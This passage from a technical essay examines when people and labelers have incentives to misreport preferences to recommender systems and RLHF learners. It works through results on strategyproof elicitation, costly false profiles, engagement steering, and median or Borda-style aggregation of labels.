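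This defeats the earlier trick because the learner never makes its offers more generous in response to a false answer. All the offers come from the same menu of payments, and the person's best item on it is the one for their true belief. Honest answers may lead to a slightly worse item, so the person could still gain a little by lying. If the remaining beliefs, scaled to length one, all lie within a distance λ of the truth, that gain is at most λ²/2, or 0.005 when λ is 0.1. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and because the questions are partly random, it holds only with high probability. Echenique and Prasad also show that even if the person lies to get this gain, the learner's estimate will, with high probability, be accurate.

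With n possible outcomes, the number of questions grows in proportion to

n^(3/2) × log n × max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ)),

where ε is the error the learner will accept and τ is the largest gain from lying. The faster, manipulable method needs a number proportional to n × log(n/ε). When τ isn't much stricter than ε, honesty multiplies the number of questions by roughly √n × log n, ignoring constant factors. That is about 4 for five outcomes and 46 for 100. The abstract calls the difference "subpolynomial", which is too generous, because √n is itself a power of n. Still, extra precision remains cheap, and the cost is tiny compared with searching through every belief. In this setting, at least, honesty needn't require many more questions.

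### When the stake is the trained model

No later event shows whether a user correctly reported a taste for short answers, whereas a weather forecast can be checked against the weather. A provider could ask users to predict their own behavior, such as whether they will read a long answer to the end, but users could then make their predictions come true.

The learner could instead choose one comparison at random and, the next time the user asks that question, give them the reply they picked. This would reward honesty if the user cared only about that reply. But the learner also uses the answers to train a model, which usually matters far more to the user than a single reply.

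The earlier user who likes terse replies would honestly pick them in about 44 of 50 comparisons. If they pick the terse reply in all 50, there is a 12% chance that the provider carries out one of the six false choices and they get a reply that suits them less. But with the earlier exaggerated gap of 6, the trained model's average reply is worth 1.61 to them instead of 0.14. Over 1,000 replies they gain about 1,470, which no reasonable reward for a single comparison could outweigh.

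Echenique and Prasad's approach can still work if the last choice determines the model. The provider would show the user two models at a time and give them the one they pick last. If the models vary on a single scale, such as from tactful to blunt, the learner could narrow 1,000 of them down to one in about ten comparisons.

It may be possible to adapt the belief algorithm to several tastes at once. The algorithm requires the value of an offer to be a weighted sum, and in the user-vector approach of Park and colleagues, the value of an answer is a weighted sum of its features. The provider would need a menu of models in which the squares of each model's features add up to the same total. It would also have to let people try each pair of models long enough to compare them, so even a few dozen questions could take a lot of their time.

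The learner's assumptions about how people choose must also be correct. Suppose it asks a user to choose between models with bluntness 3 and 7, assumes they will pick the one closer to their ideal, and discards every model above 5 if they pick 3. One user's ideal is 5.5, but they mind each point of excess bluntness three times as much as each point of excess tact. They prefer the model at 3, where their loss is 2.5, to the one at 7, where it is 4.5. An honest answer therefore eliminates their ideal model, while a false one keeps it.

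Finally, the provider has to commit to not training later versions on the same answers, or the user will have a reason to choose answers for their effect on those versions instead.

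## Repeated use: what it costs to keep up a false profile

A model that keeps learning from everyday use gives the user a continuing reason to choose reports for their effect on the model, but it can also make false reports harder to keep up. Clicking a button under a sample answer takes little effort, while a user who wants to appear to love long answers may have to spend weeks reading them. Whether this deters people depends on how far the false profile is from their real tastes and how often they have to act against those tastes.

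### Posing as someone who never cycles

In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) use a cycling subsidy to study what a person gives up by maintaining a false profile. A public authority wants more people to cycle, so it subsidizes each bike trip. It offers more to people who dislike cycling, because they need more persuading. A keen cyclist therefore has a reason to pretend to dislike it.

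The game repeats on every trip. The authority looks at the person's past choices and works out which of several known profiles makes those choices most likely. It then offers the subsidy it has announced for that profile, which the person receives only if they cycle. Choices are partly random, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the more a person gains from cycling, including the subsidy, the more often they cycle.

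An honest person chooses with the probabilities of their own profile. A manipulator adopts the probabilities of another profile on every trip, but still enjoys or dislikes each trip according to their real tastes. The paper splits the result into two parts:

advantage = gain from manipulation − cost of manipulation.

A person who keeps up a false profile loses by choosing as somebody else would, with the loss measured at the subsidies an honest person would get. They gain because their false choices lead the authority to offer larger subsidies.

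The researchers fitted three profiles to records of London journeys from 2012 to 2015, and these turned out to favor cycling, public transport and driving. The cyclist values a bike trip at 36p more than the alternatives and cycles on 52% of trips, whereas the driver cycles on about 4%. The cyclist gets no subsidy, the public transport user gets 15p and the driver gets 91p. The researchers took the 91p from a Norwegian experiment that paid people two kroner per kilometer cycled, and set the authority's budget preferences to match it.

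Suppose the authority asked people for their profiles and believed their answers. A cyclist who claimed to be a driver would gain 127p from each bike trip and cycle on 59% of trips, an average of about 74p per trip. An honest cyclist would gain 19p per trip, so lying would earn them 55p more.

If the authority watches behavior instead, the cyclist has to choose as a driver would to qualify for the subsidy, which means giving up most of the cycling trips that would earn it. Even once the authority believes them, they cycle and collect the 91p on only about one trip in 21. The pretense is worth 6p per trip, 13p less than honesty.

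Araldo and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 18 trips each. These are the average totals for a cyclist who poses as someone else:

| False profile | How the authority learns it | Gain | Cost | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public transport user | Believes a declaration | £1.47 | £0 | £1.47 |
| Driver | Believes a declaration | £10.04 | £0 | £10.04 |
| Public transport user | Watches choices | £0.36 | £3.34 | −£2.99 |
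| Driver | Watches choices | £0.49 | £3.36 | −£2.87 |

### How fast the gain can grow

On the first trip the authority has seen nothing, so a manipulator gains nothing. The gain can grow as false choices accumulate, and the paper limits how quickly. Let R be the difference between the manipulator's average payoff at the largest subsidy and at the smallest. Let I be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two profiles' choices on a single trip, at whichever subsidy makes it largest. On trip t,

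gain ≤ R × √((t − 1) × I / 2).

The gain can't exceed R times how far the false choices shift the probabilities of the different subsidies. That shift depends on the evidence the authority has seen, which grows by at most I per trip. By a standard inequality, the limit on the shift is proportional to the square root of the evidence, so quadrupling the number of earlier trips only doubles the limit on the gain.

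Let C be the smallest cost of the imitation at any of the subsidies. Imitation can't pay on any trip for which

t < 1 + (2 / I) × (C / R)².

For a cyclist posing as a driver, the London figures give C = 17.5p, R = 4.7p and I = 1.12. The right-hand side of the condition is then 25.8, which rules out a profit on the first 25 trips. For a cyclist posing as a public transport user, the condition rules out a profit on the first 23 trips.

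In this example the condition is much too cautious. Probabilities can't shift by more than 1, so the gain can't exceed R, which is 4.7p. The cost is at least 17.5p, so the imitation still loses money on the 26th trip and every later one. The paper's long-run averages are consistent with this, with losses of 13p a trip for posing as a driver and 17p for posing as a public transport user. When two profiles are this different, the square-root limit exceeds R by the third trip. The limit is more informative for profiles that take many rounds to tell apart.

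### When posing is cheap

The paper concludes from its bound that an authority may be better protected when it finds profiles hard to distinguish, because the limit on the gain is lower. But similar profiles are also easier to imitate, and the two effects can cancel out.

Suppose a rule paid the full 91p subsidy to people who would cycle on 47% of trips without it, and nothing to our cyclist, who would cycle on 52%. Posing as one of these people costs the cyclist only about 2p a trip while the subsidy is zero. The authority would need several hundred trips to tell the two apart reliably, so the gain would come slowly. Once convinced, the authority would pay the cyclist the subsidy on 53% of trips, leaving the cyclist 49p a trip better off than if they had been honest. The paper's condition would guarantee deterrence only on the first trip.

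The authority in the paper wouldn't use a rule with a threshold, because its subsidies change gradually with how much a person likes cycling, but a provider often would. If the provider allows some restricted behavior only for users whose estimated expertise is above a threshold, a user just below it has to change very little to qualify.

The London result also depends on the amounts of money involved. If the driver's subsidy were £2.40 instead of 91p, the cyclist would eventually profit from the imitation, despite hardly ever cycling. At 91p, someone who preferred cycling by less than about 9p would also profit from imitation, because they would be giving up trips they barely cared about.

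Araldo and colleagues assume that a manipulator picks one profile and sticks to it because, they argue, ordinary people don't carry out complicated long-range plans. This assumption excludes someone who drives for a month until the subsidy rises and then starts cycling. That strategy could work better than constant imitation, although it wouldn't necessarily beat honesty. The simulated cyclists also follow the same choice model that the authority uses to classify them, so the results don't show what real people would do if offered the money.

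A more basic difference between a language model and a subsidy is that the model's user can enjoy the reward of a false profile without exposing it. The cyclist can't, but the earlier lay user who posed as a clinician would get exact drug doses whenever they asked, and would put up with dense medical shorthand in return. If the doses are worth 3 to them and the burden of the shorthand is 1, they come out 2 ahead in each conversation and 200 ahead after a hundred. Repetition deters this user only if most of the burden comes before the learner is convinced, or if the user rarely needs the doses.

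### Reports that nobody has to live with

Earlier work on this kind of game assumes that one side reports a profile and the other side believes it at once. Araldo and colleagues consider this assumption too pessimistic. They prove that it makes the cost of manipulation zero, because a person who has declared a false profile can go on choosing whatever they like.

The comparison labels used in RLHF are much closer to this pessimistic case than to the cycling one. A user who marks the longer of two sample answers as better doesn't have to use that answer, so the label affects them only through the model trained on it. Fifty false comparisons take a few minutes of clicking, and a false sentence in a stored profile takes even less time. The London result therefore gives no reason to expect honest labels from an ordinary feedback form.

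A provider could give each label consequences for the user by showing two replies to a question they need answered, deleting the one they reject and continuing the conversation from the other. Someone who prefers terse replies but pretends to prefer long ones would then have to read many long ones.

This does much less to stop people exaggerating tastes they really have. The earlier user who exaggerates by picking the terse reply in all 50 comparisons suffers only in the six or so where a longer one would have suited them better. If their true gap is 2 and the randomness in the Bradley–Terry model reflects real variation in what suits them, the average loss is

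ln(1 + e²) − 2 = 0.127

per comparison, or about 6.3 over all 50. Exaggerating raised the value of the trained model's average reply by 1.47, so the user recovers the whole cost within five replies.

People can also find easy ways to produce evidence that looks hard to fake. Listening time looks hard to fake because it takes as long to listen to a song you hate as to one you love, but people can leave music playing without listening to it. One participant in the music study by Cen and colleagues reported leaving a playlist of a certain genre running for a day or two to change their recommendations. Another described walking out of the room while something they disliked was playing. A second account also makes a false profile easier to keep up, because a person can maintain the profile on one account and use the other for what they enjoy.

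### Refusing something tempting

The cyclist who poses as a driver takes money intended for somebody else. Strategic behavior seems easier to defend when the learner's aim, rather than the user's, is questionable. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines what it takes for a user to steer an algorithm that maximizes engagement.

Users in this model choose deliberately whether to open an item, but how long they then stay depends on impulse. In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. In another, a chatbot's owner charges for each call and so earns more from long sessions, while an engineer who wants a quick answer would prefer short ones.

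The user moves first by settling on a way of responding to recommendations. The algorithm has enough data to learn how different kinds of user respond, and it then recommends whatever will hold their attention longest. This reverses the usual order in mechanism design, where the designer announces a rule and people respond to it.

Suppose a tempting item holds a user for 10 minutes on average and a rewarding one for 5. Her chance of stopping in any given minute is then 0.1 for the tempting item and 0.2 for the rewarding one, so the ratio of the two stopping rates is 0.5. If she opens both items every time, the tempting one is the better choice for the algorithm to recommend. She has to open it less than half the time to make it the worse choice.

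Now suppose that she values the rewarding item at 1 and the tempting one at 0.8. Most other users prefer the tempting item, so the algorithm shows it to her first. If she refuses it, she gives up 0.8. But only users like her ever refuse it, so the algorithm now knows what kind of user she is and recommends the rewarding item from then on. She gains 0.2 on each later recommendation, and four of these gains repay the refusal. Counting the refusal itself, she has to look at least five steps ahead:

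critical horizon = r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)) = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5,

where r(b) is the reward from the rewarding item and r(a) the reward from the tempting one. Formally, the user discounts each later step by a factor γ, and her horizon is 1 / (1 − γ). Steering pays only if this is longer than the critical horizon, which Shirali uses as a measure of the "burden of alignment".

A user with a shorter horizon opens whatever she gets, so the algorithm keeps showing her the tempting item. She loses 0.2 at every step, and her total loss grows without limit. A more patient user loses only what she gives up in her first refusal. If the tempting item were worth 0.95, the critical horizon would be 20 steps, because such small gains would take longer to add up. But a short-sighted user would also lose less at each step, so a long critical horizon doesn't always mean serious harm.

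How much she has to give up also depends on other users. If enough people share her tastes, the algorithm predicts refusals and starts with the rewarding item, so she gives nothing up. Given the viewing times above, and if everyone refuses the item they like less, this happens only when her group makes up more than two-thirds of all users. In a smaller group, members have to turn down things they would have enjoyed to get the recommendations they want.

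Shirali suggests giving users another way to show disinterest, such as a small extra button that costs them some effort. Suppose clicking it costs 0.1. The user can now click the button and still open the tempting item almost half the time. At that first step she gets 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3, whereas an outright refusal would have given her nothing. The critical horizon falls to

(1 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.8) = 3.5 steps.

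If clicking the button took no effort, this would fall only to 3. She would still have to withhold some engagement, because if she clicked but opened the tempting item every time, the algorithm would have exact information about what she wanted and still show her the item that held her longer. The effort of clicking doesn't help her. A provider can use an ordeal (a deliberate inconvenience) to deter people from posing as a different type of user, but here people who prefer the tempting item already have no reason to click.

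The user refuses an item worth 0.8 to her, which makes it look worthless. A learner that treated the refusal as her true preference would get her tastes wrong, but refusing gets her the recommendations she values most. If the algorithm maximized her reward instead of her viewing time, she could respond honestly and get the same result, as the baseline proof for a single user showed.

The model makes steering look easier than it probably is. It assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that the algorithm has accurate information about how each kind of user behaves, and that there are only two items. Someone on a real platform may refuse a distracting video several times without seeing any change in the recommendations, and has no way of knowing how many more refusals it would take.

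### When the platform gains as well

A strategic user doesn't always leave the platform worse off. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) show this in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* with a film platform that earns something from every click. The platform recognizes only three kinds of viewer: those who click on horror, those who click on comedies and those who click on anything.

Suppose the platform has 100 horror films and 100 comedies, and one viewer enjoys 60 of the horror films and 10 of the comedies. If they click on everything they enjoy, the platform classifies them as liking both genres and recommends from all 200 films at random. The viewer then enjoys and clicks on 35% of what they see. If they ignore every comedy, the platform classifies them as a horror fan and shows them almost only horror. They then click on about 60% of recommendations, which is better for both the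 viewer and the platform.

The viewer gains because the platform's categories are too crude, much as the earlier user gained because their reward model had a single weight for length. Keeping up the false profile also requires little sacrifice. Cen and colleagues include a penalty for departing from one's natural behavior, but it applies only when a comedy the viewer likes appears, and the platform soon stops showing comedies. Shirali's user likewise gives up the tempting item once, whereas the cyclist in London has to repeat the sacrifice on every trip.

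In the 2023 model, the platform earns at least as much from strategic viewers as from naive ones, as long as it doesn't change its algorithm. But the data can mislead the platform if it uses them for another purpose. Suppose it decides to show less violence and checks whether this viewer would accept more comedies. From its records, the viewer appears never to click on comedies, but they actually enjoy 10 in every 100. Cen and colleagues also show that adding more categories of viewer, which should improve the recommendations, can reduce the platform's earnings, because strategic viewers change their behavior when the categories change.

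A platform might respond by switching to a signal that users haven't thought of manipulating, such as how quickly they scroll. The paper warns that users will learn about this too, and that the contest will erode their trust. It proposes algorithms that give users no reason to act strategically and guarantee them a minimum benefit. One suggestion is to let users choose between several algorithms, which amounts to showing them the menu.

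### What people actually do

The best test in this literature is the music experiment by Cen and colleagues, which varied what people believed about the algorithm and whether they expected recommendations from it. After exclusions, 657 people each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Any participants told what the algorithm tracked were told just before the second session.

Compared with people who got no such information, those in the likes group gave 2.9 more likes and dislikes on average, and those in the listening-time group gave 3.0 fewer. Neither message significantly affected the average time people spent on a song. In the listening-time group, the gap between time spent on songs people stayed with and songs they skipped may have widened slightly, but the effect was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

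The effort of manipulation could explain this pattern, because sitting through a dull song takes more effort than pressing a button. Another possible explanation, which the researchers suspect, is that people start out believing that explicit feedback counts for more than listening time, and so put their effort into the feedback.

The prospect of personalized recommendations had broader effects. Participants who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls. They also spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these participants gave up some enjoyment to sort through more songs and train the system. They doubt that participants were just trying to please the experimenters, because participants could not tell from the promise of recommendations which behavior to change.

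The effect was larger among people who used music services more than once a week. They gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes when they expected recommendations, while less frequent users gave 1.5 more. This suggests that the people with the most to gain put in the most effort. Older participants adapted as well as younger ones, in somewhat different ways. The experiment was too small to measure these differences between groups precisely.

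None of this shows that people gave false reports. A person who expects recommendations and presses "like" more often may be reporting more of the songs they like.

The survey in which 47% of participants reported adjusting their behavior is more direct evidence of manipulation, but it relies on self-reports. Another 28% reported no such adjustment, and the remaining answers were unclear. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% is only a rough figure because its standard deviation is 19 percentage points.

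Haupt and colleagues (2023) model users who exaggerate what sets them apart, and also present evidence from people who use recommender systems. Shirali cites the study as empirical support for such exaggeration. Cen and colleagues group the study with earlier research that relied mainly on self-reported surveys, which can show that people say they exaggerate but not how much they do it.

Outside the laboratory, Cen and colleagues mention Uber drivers who accepted and canceled rides differently after the company changed its algorithm, and TikTok users who scrolled differently once they learned that the app tracked their scrolling. A driver who turns down a ride loses money, so at least some people will give up money to influence an algorithm when their income depends on it.

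Boutilier and colleagues, who study recommender systems using mechanism design, think this kind of strategic behavior is probably limited. The experiment doesn't refute them, because it lasted only a few minutes and its participants knew which signals mattered. Users of most platforms have to guess. A listener on a real service may gain little from each click and have no clear way to tell whether it worked. The survey suggests that many people try anyway, but giving an occasional strategic thumbs-up takes much less effort than keeping up a false profile for months.

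A personal assistant may give people more reason to report strategically, because they can ask for the same thing twice to see whether the answers have changed, and may rely on it every day at work. If strategic behavior is still rare, it will do little damage to a provider that only wants to match people's tastes. A provider that withholds restricted behavior has more reason to worry, because the few users who badly want that behavior are also the most likely to put up with the drawbacks of a false profile.

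## Several strategic reporters: what strategyproof RLHF can and cannot do

When a user trains only their own model, no other labelers influence it. Ordinary RLHF trains one model on many people's labels, so a labeler can misreport their preferences to make the model suit them better and others worse. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Kleine Buening and colleagues study how far a learner can prevent this without paying anyone.

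In the paper's setup, k labelers value an answer by a weighted sum of its d known features, as in the user-vector approach. Each labeler judges n comparisons that the provider fixes in advance. The learner then looks for the policy (the model's way of choosing answers) with the highest average value across the labelers, which the paper calls average social welfare.

### One labeler against the rest

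Suppose the two features are humor and detail. The first labeler cares only about humor, so her weights are (1, 0). The second cares only about detail, so his are (0, 1). The model can give answer a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or answer b, with features (3/4, 0). The first labeler considers reporting the weights (1, −1), as if she disliked detail.

| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the first labeler | 0.5 | 0.75 |
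| True value to the second labeler | 0.5 | 0 |
| True average | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Value the first labeler claims | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average after the false claim | 0.25 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, the learner chooses a. After the first labeler's false claim, it chooses b, which raises her utility from 1/2 to 3/4 and leaves the second labeler with a utility of 0. The first labeler doesn't care about detail, so she loses nothing by lying.

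Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example against Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method by Zhong and colleagues (2024) that maximizes a cautious estimate of the average. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), which maximizes the utility of the worst-off labeler. If the second labeler's weights are (1/2, 1/2), answer a is worth 1/2 to both people, while b is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. With honest reports, the learner would choose a. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike detail, a appears worthless to her, and the learner switches to b to protect her.

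One liar can do much more damage than this. Suppose nine labelers put a weight of 1 on accuracy, and a tenth cares only about humor. The model can give an accurate answer worth almost 1 to each of the nine, or a useless answer with a little humor, worth 0.01 to the tenth, and many emoji, which none of the ten care about. If the learner accepts weights as high as 9, the tenth labeler can falsely report a weight that high on emoji and get the useless answer chosen. Average utility then falls from 0.90 to 0.001, while the tenth labeler gains 0.01.

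According to the paper, a single strategic labeler can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad. This is possible only if the labeler can claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. Capping each weight at 1 would stop the emoji lie from working, but not the lie about detail.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

No way of combining the labels solves the problem completely. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed why for elections in which each voter ranks the options and a rule picks one winner. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favorite always wins.

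To apply this to RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues consider a single prompt with many possible answers and treat each answer as its own feature, so that a labeler can rank the answers in any order. Each labeler values their favorite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and the rest at almost 0. A strategyproof learner would then be a strategyproof voting rule. By the theorem, it must either follow one fixed labeler's ranking or have at most two answers it can ever choose.

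Both possibilities can turn out badly. Suppose there are ten labelers and the learner always picks the first labeler's favorite answer. The other nine rank that answer last, and their favorite is her second choice. Average utility is then about 0.1, when her second choice would have given nearly 1. If the learner only chooses between two answers, everyone may want a third, and average utility is then close to zero.

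So every strategyproof learner in some case falls short of the best average utility by about (k − 1)/k, on a scale where a favorite answer is worth 1. In that case it does k times worse than the best policy, and more data doesn't help. This worst-case result doesn't measure how much a typical group would lose.

For learners that use chance, the paper relies on a related theorem of Gibbard's but states it a little too strongly, as allowing only mixtures of dictatorships and votes between two options. A rule that picks at random between one labeler's two favorite answers is also strategyproof, but it isn't such a mixture. The deterministic result is therefore better supported. Letting a randomly chosen labeler decide still guarantees 1/k of the best average utility when there are k labelers and no utility is negative, because each labeler has a 1 in k chance of getting their favorite.

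### Medians and majorities

The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order. When the options lie on a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own ideal, many rankings can't occur, and choosing the median of the reported ideals is strategyproof. In the earlier example, three people who wanted answer lengths of 5, 6 and 7 could manipulate the mean. The median is 6, and none of them can get a length they prefer by lying.

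We can also see this from each person's menu. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* restates an old result that a rule for several people is strategyproof exactly when each person gets their favorite from a menu that only the others' reports determine. When the others report 6 and 7, the person who wants 5 can get any length from 6 to 7, and likes 6 best. The person who wants 7 can get any length from 5 to 6, and also likes 6 best. The person who wants 6 can get any length from 5 to 7. A shared model is difficult because one outcome has to be everybody's favorite from their own menu.

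With several features, Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of the labelers' weights separately for each feature. This works only under what they call the hyperrectangle assumption. Each policy the model could follow produces answers with some average value for each feature, and these averages, plotted as one point per policy, must fill a box. The provider can then set each feature's average anywhere in its range without affecting the others, so the best policy for any set of weights maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative weight.

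So only the sign of each median matters, and that sign is a majority vote on whether people want more or less of the feature. Someone who likes humor gains nothing by claiming to love it, because their vote already counts in favor. If the median is still negative, no positive report from them will change its sign.

Without the box, the median can reward a false report even when the learner knows every report exactly. Suppose only answers a and b from the first example are available, and three labelers have weights (1, 0.4), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0). The medians are (0.6, 0.4), which make a worth 0.5 and b worth 0.45, so the learner chooses a. The first labeler gets 0.7 from a but would get 0.75 from b. If she reports a weight of 0 on detail, the second median falls to 0 and the learner chooses b.

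Real answers often involve trade-offs like this one. A model can't be both as brief and as thorough as possible, so the box assumption fits some pairs of features much better than others. In the impossibility proof, making one answer more likely makes the others less likely, which also rules out a box. The positive result for the median therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

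The learner doesn't see anyone's weights, only their picks. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's picks most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. It has five steps:

1. For each labeler i, compute the estimate θ̂ᵢ from their n comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence set Cᵢ around it, containing every set of weights that the labeler might plausibly have.
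3. Choose one set of weights from each Cᵢ and take the median feature by feature. Do this for every possible choice, and collect the results in a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest value it would have under any plausible median.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

The confidence sets are wider for features that the comparisons hardly tested. Let xᵢⱼ be the difference in features between the two answers in labeler i's comparison j. The matrix Σᵢ is the average of xᵢⱼxᵢⱼᵀ over the n comparisons, and it records how thoroughly they tested each direction. A set of weights θ belongs to Cᵢ if

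√((θ − θ̂ᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ (θ − θ̂ᵢ)) ≤ f, where f is roughly √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here δ is the chance that the provider will accept of some labeler's true weights falling outside their set. Quadrupling n halves the width.

The uncertainty gives people a small reason to exaggerate. Suppose the model can set one feature, humor, anywhere from −1 (solemn) to 1 (full of jokes). Three labelers have weights of 0.3, 2 and −1, and the learner estimates these correctly but allows for an error of 0.8 either way. The median weight could then be anything from −0.5 to 1.1. Any setting other than 0 risks a loss, so the cautious learner sets humor to 0.

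The labeler whose weight is 0.3 would like more jokes. If he answers as though his weight were 3, the lowest plausible median rises to 1.2 and the learner sets humor to 1, so he gains 0.3. Only someone whose preference is weak compared with the uncertainty can gain this way, so the gain is small.

### What the two guarantees promise

The first guarantee limits that gain. For each labeler i, with probability at least 1 − δ,

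gain from misreporting ≤ constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

κᵢ is the largest value of √(z(π)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ z(π)) over all policies π, where z(π) is the average feature vector of the answers that π gives. It is large when some policy would rely heavily on features that the labeler's comparisons barely tested. For example, with one feature that takes values up to 1, κᵢ is 1 if the answers in each comparison differ by 1, and 10 if they differ by only 0.1. In the second case, the provider needs a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

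RLHF results of this kind usually require good data only about the best policy, but here the provider needs good data about every policy, because a labeler who lies could steer the model toward any of them. κᵢ depends only on the questions, so labelers can't affect it through their answers, though users who write their own prompts could.

The constant can be large because the proof includes a factor of 2 + exp(−m) + exp(m), where m is the largest reward an answer can have. This factor is about 5 when m is 1, but about 150 when m is 5, because people with strong preferences answer so predictably that their picks reveal little about how strong those preferences are. With five features, m at 5, and κᵢ and the other constants at 1, each labeler would have to answer over 100,000 comparisons to bring the bound down to 1. The actual gain may well be far smaller than the bound, but the theorem doesn't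 guarantee a small gain with anything like 50 comparisons.

The second guarantee concerns average utility. If everyone reports truthfully, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy falls short of the best one by at most

constant × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here κ* measures coverage as κᵢ does, but only for the best policy, π*, and takes the worst value among the labelers. The same bound holds if labelers follow any dominant strategy they have under the algorithm.

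The second term comes from estimating everyone's weights. Because it has a factor of k, doubling the number of labelers means each has to answer four times as many comparisons to keep the term roughly constant. The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean, and it is supposed to vanish as the number of labelers grows.

That last claim needs an extra assumption, such as that labelers' tastes are spread symmetrically around the mean. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the lemma behind the first term requires only that labelers' weights come from a distribution in which extreme values are rare. But a large sample's median approaches the population's median, which can differ from the population's mean. Suppose 70% of labelers slightly dislike jokes, with a weight of −0.1, and 30% love them, with a weight of 1. The mean is 0.23, so the best policy sets humor to 1. The median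 is −0.1, so the algorithm sets humor to −1. The shortfall is 0.46, and more labelers or more data would not reduce it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend both results to tasks with several steps, such as conversations, but leave for future work any rewards that aren't a weighted sum of known features. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how the algorithm performs on a real language model or with people trying to manipulate it.

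### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Most RLHF pools everyone's comparisons instead of estimating each labeler's weights. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2023, cited in Kleine Buening and colleagues) pointed out that this implicitly applies a voting rule called the Borda count, which can give labelers a reason to misreport. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the most points wins.

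If every pair of answers appears equally often and each answer has its own score, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, which ranks them by total wins. Training stops when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins.

Three labelers rank four answers. Two rank them A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, C, D, A. Then A has 6 points, B has 7, C has 4 and D has 1, so B wins. If one of the first two labelers claims the ranking A, C, D, B, then A still has 6 points but B falls to 5, and A wins. This labeler lied by picking C over B and D over B, even though neither comparison involves A, the answer they were trying to help.

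### Labels that have a direction but no strength

*Algorithmic Impact*, from August 2026, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It shows that pooled RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule as labelers become perfectly consistent. A labeler who always picks the answer they prefer reveals only which answer that is, so they can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it.

The argument assumes that the model chooses between the same kinds of pairs that labelers saw, picking each answer with some probability. The model's impact is an average over all pairs. Each pair contributes the first answer's features minus the second's, multiplied by the amount by which the model's probability of choosing the first answer exceeds one half. A labeler's utility, relative to a model that chooses at random, is the sum over features of the labeler's weight on each feature times the model's impact on it.

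When training on pooled labels stops, each labeler gets the same total utility from the trained model as from a lottery that draws a labeler at random for each pair and follows their choice. If ten labelers see a pair and six prefer the casual answer, the lottery picks the casual answer 60% of the time. A labeler who flips their label moves the lottery toward the answer they like less. This always lowers their total utility, even though the fitted model may also shift on other pairs.

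We can apply this to the Borda example. Suppose the lying labeler values A, B, C and D at 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the model produces whichever of the four answers has the highest score, the two lies change the result from B to A and gain the labeler 1. If the model instead chooses between pairs, with all six pairs equally common, the same two lies lower the labeler's average utility by

(1/6) × (1/3) × (1 + 2) = 1/6,

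because each lie affects one pair in six, the labeler has a third of the votes, and the preferences they misstated were worth 1 and 2. So the two findings are compatible. The Borda count rewards lies when a learner turns pooled scores into a single winner, and it stops rewarding them when the model answers each pair in proportion to the votes.

The result also doesn't contradict the example about humor and detail. That learner estimates how strongly each labeler feels and adds up the strengths, so an invented dislike of detail can outweigh a real taste for it. A learner that gave each labeler one vote would choose a half the time and b half the time. The first labeler couldn't improve on that by misreporting, but average utility would be 0.44, compared with 0.5 for the original learner with honest reports.

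Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem isn't an obstacle here because each pair has only two options, and a person's utility is a sum over pairs. For the median, the box assumption similarly lets the learner treat each feature as a separate vote between more and less. In both cases the learner ignores the strength of people's preferences.

Several of the conditions are likely to fail in practice. Providers often want a model that gives good answers most of the time, not in proportion to votes. If 60% of labelers prefer the casual answer and the reference model is neutral, a model trained with a penalty weight β of 0.1 gives that answer 98% of the time. With only two answers, this is a majority vote and still gives nobody a reason to lie. With many answers, the model comes close to picking the Borda winner.

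Real labelers are also inconsistent, which leaves room to exaggerate. Someone whose true gap is 1 picks their preferred answer 73% of the time when answering honestly, but could pick it every time. With ten equally weighted labelers, this raises the model's probability of giving that answer by 2.7 percentage points and gains the labeler 0.027. Someone with a gap of g gains g / (1 + exp(g)) divided by the number of labelers, which never exceeds 0.28 divided by that number, so one person in a large pool has little reason to exaggerate.

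The rule must also fix each person's share of the votes before any labels arrive. Otherwise, people can gain influence by submitting more labels, even if they report honestly. If ten users volunteer feedback and one submits ten times as much as each of the others, that user has 53% of the votes.

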